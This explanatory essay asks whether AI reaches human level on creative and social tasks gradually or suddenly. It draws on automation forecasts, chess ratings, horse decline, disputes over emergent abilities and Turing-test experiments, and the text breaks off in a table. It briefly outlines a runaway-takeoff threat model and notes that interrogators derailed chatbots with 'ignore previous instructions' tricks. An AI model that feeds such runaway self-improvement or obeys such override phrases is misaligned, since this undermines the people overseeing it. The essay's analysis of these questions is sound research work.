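# Does AI reach human level on creative and social tasks gradually or at a single threshold?

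## What creative and social tasks are, and what "human level" can mean

Researchers disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) comes to match people at creative and social work. Some expect it to improve in small, measurable steps, while others expect it to remain clearly worse than people for a long time and then reach human level at a single threshold. A creative task requires a product that is both new and valuable, such as a story, a design or a set of ideas. Success in a social task depends on how other people respond, as in conversation, persuasion, negotiation or care.

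Whether AI seems to have reached human level in 2026 depends on the task. People can mistake a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word) for another person in a five-minute text chat. But AI agents, which are models with the tools to carry out long jobs on a computer, still fail most paid design work. The best agent in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* fell short of the professional on about 84% of freelance projects.

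### Why creative and social work became the test case

Much of the debate goes back to Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which examined how much of US employment computers could take over. They thought machine learning could already handle almost any task with enough data, except where it faced one of three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation (such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

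They argued that the hard part of automating creativity was value. They considered novelty fairly easy to produce, since programs had been making original line drawings and composing music for decades. But for a program to aim at value, somebody would have to state clearly what makes a picture or a joke good, and people disagree about that between cultures and over time. In social tasks, computers were poor at recognising emotion as it happened and responding sensibly. They also lacked the "common sense" that people rely on and find hard to put into words.

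To quantify this, Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates what each occupation demands. They picked nine variables, six of which describe creative and social intelligence. The table below gives the average scores, from 0 to 100, for the jobs they placed at low and at high risk of automation.

| Variable | What it covers | Low-risk jobs | High-risk jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
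| Originality | Unusual or clever ideas, creative solutions | 51 | 32 |
| Fine arts | Knowledge for composing, producing and performing works of art | 12 | 1.3 |
| Social perceptiveness | Noticing others' reactions and understanding them | 51 | 37 |
| Negotiation | Bringing people together and reconciling differences | 44 | 30 |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds or behaviour | 48 | 32 |
| Assisting and caring for others | Personal, medical or emotional support | 48 | 34 |

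With a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about, giving a 1 if a computer could do every task in the job and a 0 if not. An algorithm then learned how the labels varied with the nine variables and estimated a probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the data. Each probability comes from a hidden "automatability" score $f$, which the smooth function $1/(1+e^{-f})$ converts into a number between 0 and 1. Frey and Osborne called every occupation above 0.7 high risk. The study's famous figure, 47% of US employment at high risk, depends on that cutoff.

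The algorithm matched the hand labels well on occupations it had not seen (0.894, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But those labels were the researchers' own opinions. If the labellers believed that originality protects jobs, the algorithm would reproduce that belief. The study is therefore good evidence of what well-informed people in 2013 thought was hard for machines, but weaker evidence of what was actually hard.

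Frey and Osborne also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with two waves of automation separated by a "technological plateau". Transport, office and factory work would be automated first. The second wave would come only after engineers overcame the creative and social bottlenecks, which Frey and Osborne thought unlikely within a decade or two.

By 2023, chatbots could write sitcom scenes on request. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, published that year, Frey and Osborne revisited their 2013 argument and conceded a good deal. They now wrote that AI can potentially do social tasks that people can do remotely, as well as creative work that recombines existing ideas. They recalled having said in 2013 that a computer could in principle make a subtle joke, given a rich enough store of knowledge and some way of benchmarking the result. Models now had the text, and developers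 could steer them with human feedback on their answers. People no longer had to write down what makes a joke good, which had been the obstacle, because they could react to the model's jokes instead.

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that forecasters make a more general mistake when they look at what computers can do now and assume that future systems will do the same things, only better. Erdil's example is a passage in which Frey and Osborne say that a computer's abilities depend on the rules a programmer can write. This criticism is a little unfair, because the same study expected learning from data to take computers well beyond hand-written rules. Their mistake was the narrower assumption that creative value has to be stated explicitly.

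Frey and Osborne's reappraisal still left to people the relationships that depend on meeting in person and the conceptual leaps that could not come from recombining earlier work. Their example of such a leap was Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal from a plumbing supplier that Duchamp presented as art. It is hard to imagine a prompt that would have produced it. They also argued that language models compete with average talent rather than with stars because they learn from the mass of ordinary writing, and that scaling up existing models would not widen the scope of automation much.

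### The four choices behind "human level"

A claim that AI has reached human level is incomplete unless it specifies the task, the group of humans, the judge and the conditions of the comparison. Whether AI writes a wedding speech at human level, for example, depends heavily on each of these.

Whether AI has done a creative or social task depends on how the task is defined. InsideHook's *The "Agony" or ChatGPT* describes Sarah Roth, a bridesmaid who asked ChatGPT for a toast and used most of its five-minute text word for word. ChatGPT did the task if it was to produce a usable text, but if the task was to give the speech, Roth did a large part of it by standing up in front of her sister's guests and speaking. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes the same point about tests of paid digital work. The tasks in these tests are well defined and fairly self-contained,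 so even a high score would not mean that AI can do the whole job.

"Human level" also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Roth had never given a wedding speech, and beating a beginner's first draft is easier than beating a professional speechwriter's. Researchers choose very different standards. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts for *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems design research experiments, and took the best human attempt at each task as the mark to beat. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting what percentage of them the AI system outperforms. On such a scale, a system can pass the median person years before it reaches the 99th percentile, and either date could be reported as the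 arrival of human level.

Different judges can reach different verdicts on the same speech. *Dutch couple's marriage annulled due to ChatGPT speech* (Arab News, 2026) describes a wedding in the Dutch city of Zwolle where a friend of the couple officiated with a lighthearted speech, declaring them "not only husband and wife, but above all a team". The municipal registrar in the room let it pass, although one guest had doubts. Months later an official listened to the recording and noticed that the declaration required by law was missing, and a court ruled the marriage invalid. According to the ruling, ChatGPT wrote the text. The couple deny this in *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (NL Times, 2026), saying the friend wrote it himself and only asked the chatbot whether it was legally valid. The registrar and the court reached different verdicts whoever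 wrote the speech, but if the couple are right, the chatbot's task was a legal check rather than creative work.

Most creative work has no written standard to judge it by, as a court has in a statute. Partly for this reason, Burnell and colleagues leave creativity off their list of ten mental faculties to test. They call the quality of a creative product "highly subjective and domain specific" and propose testing related abilities instead, such as producing a wide variety of distinct ideas.

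The condition that matters most for a speech is whether the listeners know where it came from. *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* (Collins) summarises six studies by University of Kent psychologists with nearly 4,000 people in the UK. Participants saw people who used AI for personal messages, such as love letters, apologies and wedding vows, as lazier and less caring, even when the writing was good and the user was open about using AI. The abstract of an earlier version, *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence*, adds that participants also rated the work itself lower. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar penalty for creative writing that readers merely believe to be AI-made. However, the University of Michigan's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday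 messages* points out that people rarely admit to using a chatbot outside the laboratory. The success of a wedding toast could therefore depend on whether anyone asks how it was written.

Whether that penalty is a bias to remove or part of the result depends on what is being measured. For the quality of a text, blind judging seems right, since the label adds no information about the sentences. But a wedding speech is also a social act, and guests respond partly to the trouble the speaker took, so a test that hides the author misses some of what the speech was for.

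Results can also depend on time limits, tools, the number of attempts and how much a person edits the output. Frey and Osborne even argue that much of the creativity in AI-assisted work lies in the prompting and selecting. Burnell and colleagues ask that people and machines get the same instructions, response format and tools, but common practice is looser. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 tests of image understanding, of which 49 report any human result for comparison and only one states a time limit for its human participants. These tests also mostly have right answers, unlike a task such as writing a toast.

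### Jumps in ability, in score and in effect

Even with all four choices fixed, "sudden" can describe a jump in ability, in score or in effect. A jump in ability is a larger change in what systems can do than the earlier trend would predict. During training, for example, language models with more than one layer abruptly get better at using earlier text to predict what follows. A jump in score comes from the scoring method while ability rises smoothly, as when a speech rated 69 one month and 70 the next moves from "fail" to "pass". A jump in effect is a sudden change in use, jobs or law that follows a smooth rise in ability. For example, lamplighters kept working while each electric street lamp had a switch on its post, but most lost their jobs once substations controlled the lamps.

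*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the scoring effect in a simple mathematical form. Let $Z_s$ be the underlying score of a model of size $s$, and let $\tau$ be the pass mark. The test result is 1 if $Z_s \geq \tau$ and 0 otherwise, so it can jump from 0 to 1 while $Z_s$ rises gradually. Having to meet several requirements at once has a similar effect. Suppose a client accepts a design only if all ten of its elements are right, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of acceptance is $p^{10}$, which is 11% at $p = 0.80$, 35% at 0.90 and 60% at 0.95, so a modest improvement in reliability on each element produces a much larger rise in acceptance.

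Researchers disagree about how many reported jumps are of this sort. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which seem absent in small language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the choice of measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts their finding that all-or-nothing measures such as exact match showed sharp jumps where finer measures of the same models rose smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. The change during training is a good candidate for a real jump. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models and found the change in every model with more than one layer,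 at roughly the same stage of training.

The dispute is harder to settle for creative and social tasks. In arithmetic, a researcher can measure progress even while a model is failing, by checking the probability it gave to the correct answer. A toast has no correct answer, so people have to measure that progress too, through ratings or head-to-head comparisons. Without such measurements, a run of near-zero pass rates could mean that AI isn't improving, or that it is improving a lot but not yet enough to pass. Erdil, who expects many abrupt gains in ability over the coming decade, warns against drawing a straight line through scores like these, because it could put success decades or even centuries away.

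Effects on a market need separate evidence, since a market can respond late or only in part. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports on a study by Siddiq and Zhang of 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Clients' hiring also became harder to predict from a freelancer's education, history and ratings, and easier to predict from the hourly rate. This looks more like the stiffer competition Frey and Osborne expected in 2023 than the disappearance of a profession. Comparing average demand before and after a single date cannot show whether it fell suddenly or gradually.

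"Gradual" and "threshold" can therefore both describe the same history if they refer to different quantities. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that when its test of freelance projects launched, agents passed almost none of the projects, but their ratings against one another were already rising steadily from one model to the next.

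## Computer chess: how steady improvement can produce a sudden change of winner

Chess has the longest good record of machines approaching people and then passing them. It is neither a creative nor a social task, but nobody disputes who won a game, so the results don't depend on judges as the score for a wedding speech does. From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played chess programs against one another in thousands of games and published their ratings. The top program's rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3586 in 2023. The highest rating any human has reached is 2882.

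### From ratings to results

These are Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A player gains points by doing better than the ratings predicted and loses points by doing worse. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If a player leads an opponent by $D$ points, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. For an expected score of $E = 0.9$, $10^{-D/400} = 1/9$, so the player needs a lead of $D = 400 \log_{10} 9$, or about 382 points. A program with an expected score of 10% against some player is 382 points behind and has to gain 764 points to reach 90%. At 50 points a year, that takes about 15 years.

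| Years before or after parity, at 50 points a year | Program's lead | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 before | −382 | 10% |
| 3.8 before | −191 | 25% |
| Parity | 0 | 50% |
| 3.8 after | +191 | 75% |
| 7.6 after | +382 | 90% |

A steady rise in rating does not produce a steady rise in expected score. If a program is evenly matched with its opponent, another 50 rating points raise its expected score by about 7 percentage points. The same gain in rating adds about 3 percentage points if the expected score is 10%, and about a third of a percentage point if it is 1%. Somebody who watches only the results will therefore see almost no change for a long time and then a rapid change, even though the programs are improving at a steady rate.

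### Jones's ten years

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, generalizes this pattern in the essay *Horses* (December 2025), arguing that a technology improves steadily but suddenly becomes equivalent to what it replaces. In Jones's chess example, computers improved by about 50 points a year, and a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 could expect to lose 90% ten years later.

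Those numbers aren't quite consistent. Ten years at 50 points a year is 500 points, which takes a program from 19% to 81%. The essay's data are probably those in Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024), which starts in 1985, as Jones's series does. Most of that data comes from the SSDF. On the SSDF list, the best program gained 620 points between 2000 and 2010, which was faster than average but still only enough to go from 14% to 86%.

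Jones's starting date is a bigger problem. The best program was rated 2607 in 2000, so a player would have needed a rating of about 2989 to expect to score 90% against it, and no player has ever been rated that high. Against a grandmaster rated 2500, the best program's expected score took 16 years to rise from 10% to 90%, from 1990 to 2006. Against a player rated 2800, roughly a world champion's level at the time, the same rise took 11 years, from 1997 to 2008. Jones's decade is therefore about right for the best players if it starts a few years earlier. But the rise was that short only because those years include the fastest progress in the record, and at a steady rate it would have taken 15 years.

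All of this relies on Elo's formula in a case where it is weak. The SSDF rated programs mainly by their games against other programs, though it adjusted the scale in 2000 using games against people. Weaker players also tend to do somewhat better than the formula predicts.

Results from actual matches follow a similar pattern, though. In the Harvard Cup, which set grandmasters against programs, the computers took 16% of the points in 1989, 28% in 1992 and 39% in 1994. Between October 2002 and November 2003 the world's top players drew three matches against programs. Computers then won team matches in Bilbao with 71% of the points in 2004 and 67% in 2005. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz.

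The famous date is May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½, after losing to him 4–2 the year before. A gain of one and a half points over six games changed the winner, and newspapers around the world reported a change of era. The win was a real achievement, but Deep Blue was a specialised machine, and winning one short match does not establish a higher rating. On one page, the research group AI Impacts treats 1997 as the year chess programs became superhuman, and on another it uses 2006, when the best SSDF rating first passed the best human one.

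### What happened to the horses

Jones's other example, the one in the title, is horses. Engines improved slowly for about two centuries, and then, Jones writes, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The fear is that human workers could be displaced with as little warning.

The decline was real but much slower. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Csorba (1959) counted almost 26 million horses and mules on farms in 1920, 19.1 million in 1930, 14.5 million in 1940, 7.8 million in 1950 and 3.3 million in 1958. The number fell by 59% over Jones's two decades, from 1930 to 1950. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* likewise puts the US horse population 70% below its peak by 1950 and 85% below by 1960. In absolute numbers, the decline in Csorba's series was close to linear, with farms losing roughly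 half a million animals a year, or somewhat more, for nearly forty years.

One reason is that engines matched horses at different jobs at different times. Early tractors could plough, but they couldn't weed between rows of growing crops until the Farmall arrived in 1924. Rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling in the 1930s. Farms also differed. Csorba explains that a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually could not afford a tractor and its implements, and that about a third of American farms still worked a horse or mule on at least one day in 1956. Each job on each farm had its own threshold, and because these thresholds were years apart, the number of working horses and mules fell gradually. The market for illustration or copywriting might also change gradually, since clients differ in what they need and what they will tolerate.

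Economists also argue about whether people resemble horses. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three differences: engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, but AI is not a close to perfect substitute for people; people can use new technology and capital to become more productive; and people own the machines and will spend some of the gains on things other people make. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* replies that no economic law rules out permanent mass unemployment. A comment on *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* raises the related worry that comparative advantage guarantees people some work but not a living from it. This dispute is about wages once machines can do the job, and neither side's answer affects whether machines reach that point gradually or suddenly.

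### Measuring a jump in years

A change of winner can happen without any jump in ability. To find out whether chess ability itself ever jumped, one needs a test that ignores who is winning. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) supplies one. It converts each advance into the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce it, and subtracts the years that actually passed:

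$$\text{discontinuity} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past rate per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts ignores discontinuities under 10 years. It calls a discontinuity "large" if it is 100 years or more, and "robust" if it clearly departs from a well-formed trend.

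AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no discontinuity of ten years or more in the SSDF record from 1984 to 2018. The most notable jump came in 2008, when the best rating rose by 303 points in a year. The earlier average was about 57 points a year, so this was a little over five years of progress in one, or a discontinuity of four years. Part of the rise came from faster test computers, which the SSDF introduced at the same time as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3. The average program on the list gained 120 points. The record then barely moved for five years, from 3238 in 2008 to 3241 in 2013. Progress in chess can fairly be called steady over four decades, but not over many shorter periods.

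Some technologies have jumped by far more. Nuclear weapons advanced the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable advanced the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic by about 2,000 years. Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity. Ten events accounted for all of these, and Grace (2020) counts five more events with robust jumps of 10 to 100 years.

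The 32% is a loose upper limit, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. A follow-up, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, looked at 50 technologies and found 12 with a "big" discontinuity. The author guessed that about four of those would pass the stricter test, which would be 8% of the 50, and suspected that even this was too high.

Whether progress is sudden also seems to depend on what is measured. AI Impacts found large discontinuities in 11 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building. It found none in the six trends that came closer to measuring what a product is for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. How often people prefer an AI's story to a person's is more like the second kind of measure, though six trends is a small sample.

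This test has two limitations. First, the result depends on the trend one assumes. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which bends upwards more sharply. Second, ten years is a very high threshold in a field that moves as fast as AI. A system that made three years' worth of progress overnight would not meet it, even though it would surprise most people.

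### How wide the human range is

How long AI takes to go from beginner to expert level also depends on how far apart those levels are. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years, from roughly beginner strength (a rating of 800) in 1957 to Rybka's 2902 in 2006. The starting point is uncertain because it comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. For comparison, the table adds results from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and from a summary of its StarCraft study (AI Impacts, 2020).

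| Task | Human range crossed | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to above the best human | 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to above the best human | 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to above the best human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | 20 years |
| ImageNet, sorting photographs into categories | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

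The ImageNet figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it covers a narrower range, from an untrained person to a trained one. Still, it shows that how suddenly AI overtakes people can depend as much on how close together their abilities are as on how fast AI improves. Image recognition took over 14 years to reach the untrained level and only three more to reach the trained one. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in that progress, even from AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks famous. If ordinary people's performances on some creative task are close together, AI could pass most of them within a year or two without improving any faster.

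### Twenty steps, all of them right

All-or-nothing scoring can make the change even more sudden, as it did for the design whose ten elements all had to be right, and the effect grows with the number of elements. Suppose a client rejects an animated film of 20 shots if any one shot is wrong. An agent that gets each shot right 90% of the time, independently of the others, has a 12% chance of acceptance. At 95% the chance is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Over that range the average number of good shots rises only from 18 to 19.8, so counting accepted films would show a much larger improvement than counting good shots.

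The independence assumption may make the curve steeper than it is in practice. Errors often cluster in a few films and leave the rest with no bad shots, so more films pass at the lower reliability. An agent that checks its own work may also catch a bad shot before the client does.

The count of good shots is more useful for predicting progress. But a film with one ruined shot may be worth nothing to the client, so the all-or-nothing count of accepted films accurately describes the client's experience.

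### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues about emergent abilities, and this arithmetic is central to their dispute. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the abilities Wei and colleagues had in mind included multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples given in the prompt. If such abilities really arrive suddenly as models grow, nobody can forecast the next one by studying smaller models.

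Schaeffer and colleagues answer that the suddenness comes from the measure, as in the film example. A model that has to reproduce an answer exactly must get every token (a word or piece of a word) right, just as the film must have 20 good shots. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they claimed only that a jump which disappears under another measure was never unpredictable, not that sharp measures are illegitimate. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that they also allowed that some jumps might be genuine.

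In later work, Du and colleagues plotted abilities against a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, instead of its size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes their conclusion that abilities appear once the loss falls to a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains even when abilities are measured on a continuous scale.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained from different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training. On a test of adding longer numbers, the results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out around an average. To check whether exact-match scoring had caused this, the researchers replaced it with the loss on each answer's worst token, which changes continuously, and the clusters remained. A developer that trains only one model of each size could therefore see a leap between two sizes,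 even if the odds of landing in the better cluster had been improving gradually.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* also reports a real change, in which several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same point in training.

By contrast, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of the public scores of 1,186 models on one set of tests and 4,569 on a harder set. They argued that most evidence for sharp jumps came from a few flagship models. Across all the models, they found what they called "gradual emergent abilities".

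These findings conflict less than they seem to. The best evidence for real jumps comes from inside single training runs, or from narrow skills such as addition. Sun and Wang studied broad tests, which draw on many skills that may arrive at different times, much as the tractor took over different farm jobs in different years. Writing a good short story is probably more like a broad test, though none of these studies measured anything like it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, also concludes that some jumps remain when the measure changes, but it leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal workings.

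*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests testing new claims of sudden ability by using a continuous score where possible, separating easy items from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing the worked examples, and looking for an internal change that came before the visible one. Most of these checks would also work for creative tasks, with human ratings as the continuous score.

### Chimpanzees and critical mass

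A smooth rating might also hide a threshold unrelated to scoring. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* makes this case with two comparisons. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligent AI.

The first is a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron in a lump of uranium leads to an average of $k$ new ones, and adding uranium raises $k$ smoothly. After $n$ rounds, the number of neutrons has been multiplied by $k^n$. After a thousand rounds, about one neutron in 23,000 is left if $k = 0.99$, while one neutron has become about 21,000 if $k = 1.01$. A small, smooth increase in $k$ can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. The corresponding worry about AI is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still.

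The second comparison is with chimpanzees. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger, and they reached that size gradually. Yet only humans have been to the moon. The argument is that if a modest increase in the same material made that much difference once, it could do so again, perhaps when some missing piece such as long-term memory is added to AI.

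If Anyone Builds It concedes a weakness in the second comparison. Language and science may have been the thresholds for our ancestors, but they need not be thresholds for AI systems, which had some knowledge of both from the start. The nuclear comparison shows that a smooth change can have a runaway result, but not that AI is close to the point where that happens. The website acknowledges that nobody knows where the thresholds are.

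AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes the broader reply that jumps worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare in technology. Anyone who expects one at artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can do) therefore needs a reason to think AI is different. AI Impacts finds the proposed reasons "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

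## The Turing test: a pass mark for conversation

Conversation has no rating list like the one for chess. The Turing test, the best-known way to compare machines with people in conversation, gives a yes-or-no result on whether a machine can pass for a person. Several language models have now passed a standard version of the test, but the result depends heavily on the instructions a model gets, and sometimes on how many rounds the researchers run.

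### Turing's game and forecast

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think. It starts with a party game in which an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. Parity in this original game means doing as well as a man pretending to be a woman. In the version most researchers now use, a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human, and 50% is parity.

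In a sample exchange in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, an interrogator asks an imaginary witness for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge. The witness replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the witness waits about 30 seconds and gives an answer that is off by 100. So a machine can do well at this game by hiding what it is good at, and it can decline a creative task, as most people would.

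Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questions. That corresponds to a win rate of at least 30% by around 2000. Turing did not define 30% as a pass mark, but others could choose it as one, and a machine could reach it long before it reached 50%.

A pass mark turns a gradual rise in win rate into a single event. If the mark is 50%, a model with a win rate of 51% gets called the first machine to pass, even if an earlier model reached 49%. Win rates also change fastest near 50%, as expected scores did in chess.

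### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The most careful evidence comes from the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026). They first reported their main results in a March 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, appeared in PNAS in May 2026 and adds a test with longer conversations.

In each game, an interrogator spent up to five minutes exchanging messages on a split screen with two "witnesses", one human and one AI, and then decided which was the human. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment first with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) and then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone played eight games, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The 1,023 games in the analysis had a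 median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

They preregistered both experiments, publicly filing their hypotheses before collecting the data. This stopped them from choosing a definition of "pass" after seeing the win rates.

The AI witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played some games with instructions to adopt a particular persona and some without.

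| AI witness | Persona? | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The study included ELIZA to check whether the interrogators were guessing at random. If they had been, every witness would have won about half its games, and a 50% win rate would have meant nothing. They rejected ELIZA more than three-quarters of the time, so they were paying at least some attention.

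ELIZA did surprisingly well compared with GPT-4o. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because its replies seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. Interrogators compare a witness with their own ideas of a person and a machine. This also explains how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than real people, by fitting interrogators' idea of a person better than the average participant did.

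Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the sort Turing had imagined. Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by mentioning writing style or the flow of the conversation. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for derailing a chatbot, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions, but few people thought of this. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about both.

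This makes the test a reasonable measure of one social skill, keeping up a conversation with a stranger, but a poor measure of most others. The interrogator doesn't need comforting or persuading, and the conversation has no lasting consequences for anyone.

### What the prompt changed

Even without a persona, the models had a fair amount of help. They were told that they were in a Turing test and that the goal was to seem human, and they were given recent news and details that the human participants would know. The persona prompt also had them play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With this persona, GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%.

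On the rating scale used in chess, the persona raised GPT-4.5 by about 270 points. Without it, GPT-4.5 was only about 100 points above ELIZA, despite nearly sixty years of research between the two.

GPT-4o's 21% and GPT-4.5's 73% are not directly comparable, because GPT-4o played without the persona. GPT-4.5 scored 36% without it, so the prompt accounts for 37 of the 52 percentage points between them. Readers who miss this will probably conclude that OpenAI's models suddenly learned to pass as human. GPT-4o may well have been capable of a much higher score. In an earlier experiment, it was given a persona, and interrogators who talked to a single witness and judged whether it was human called GPT-4o human 77% of the time.

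That two-party figure is the share of conversations in which people judged the machine human, not a win rate, so parity means matching the rate for real humans rather than reaching 50%. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that people took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of two-party conversations, well above ELIZA's 22% but below the rate for real humans.

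Jones and Bergen don't think the need for a persona prompt undermines the pass, because every program needs instructions of some kind and a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. They concede that the failure without a persona is significant. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models are able to seem human but less able to work out what that would take.

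The date at which a model passes depends heavily on the prompt. Meta released LLaMa-3.1-405B in July 2024, and Jones and Bergen reported in March 2025 that it had passed, though the model had not changed. They had also tried five prompts on seven models in an exploratory study and taken the best performers into the main experiment, so a different search might have produced an earlier pass or none. A pass therefore shows only that the ability existed by that date. The comparison with people is also slightly uneven, because nobody coached the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have done as well as the models if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

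### When does a win rate count as a pass?

Jones and Bergen tested two rules. Under the main rule, a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. The stricter rule requires a win rate significantly above 50%.

Suppose a machine wins $w$ of $n$ games. If interrogators were guessing, it would win $n/2$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. The distance from chance, in standard deviations, is

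$$z = \frac{w - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

By a common convention, a result is significantly below chance if $z$ is under −1.645 and significantly above chance if $z$ is over 1.645. Guessing would produce each of these results about 5% of the time.

GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of its 76 games on Prolific, or 42%. Chance would give 38 wins with a standard deviation of 4.36, so $z = -6/4.36 = -1.4$. That is not significantly below chance, so it passes under the main rule. If it had won the same 42% over 304 games (128 wins), $z$ would be −2.8 and it would fail. The table applies both rules to this hypothetical case and to some real ones.

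| Witness and interrogators | Wins | Win rate | $z$ | "Not below 50%" | "Above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona, Prolific | 111 of 147 | 76% | +6.2 | Pass | Pass |
| LLaMa, persona, undergraduates | 49 of 108 | 45% | −1.0 | Pass | Fail |
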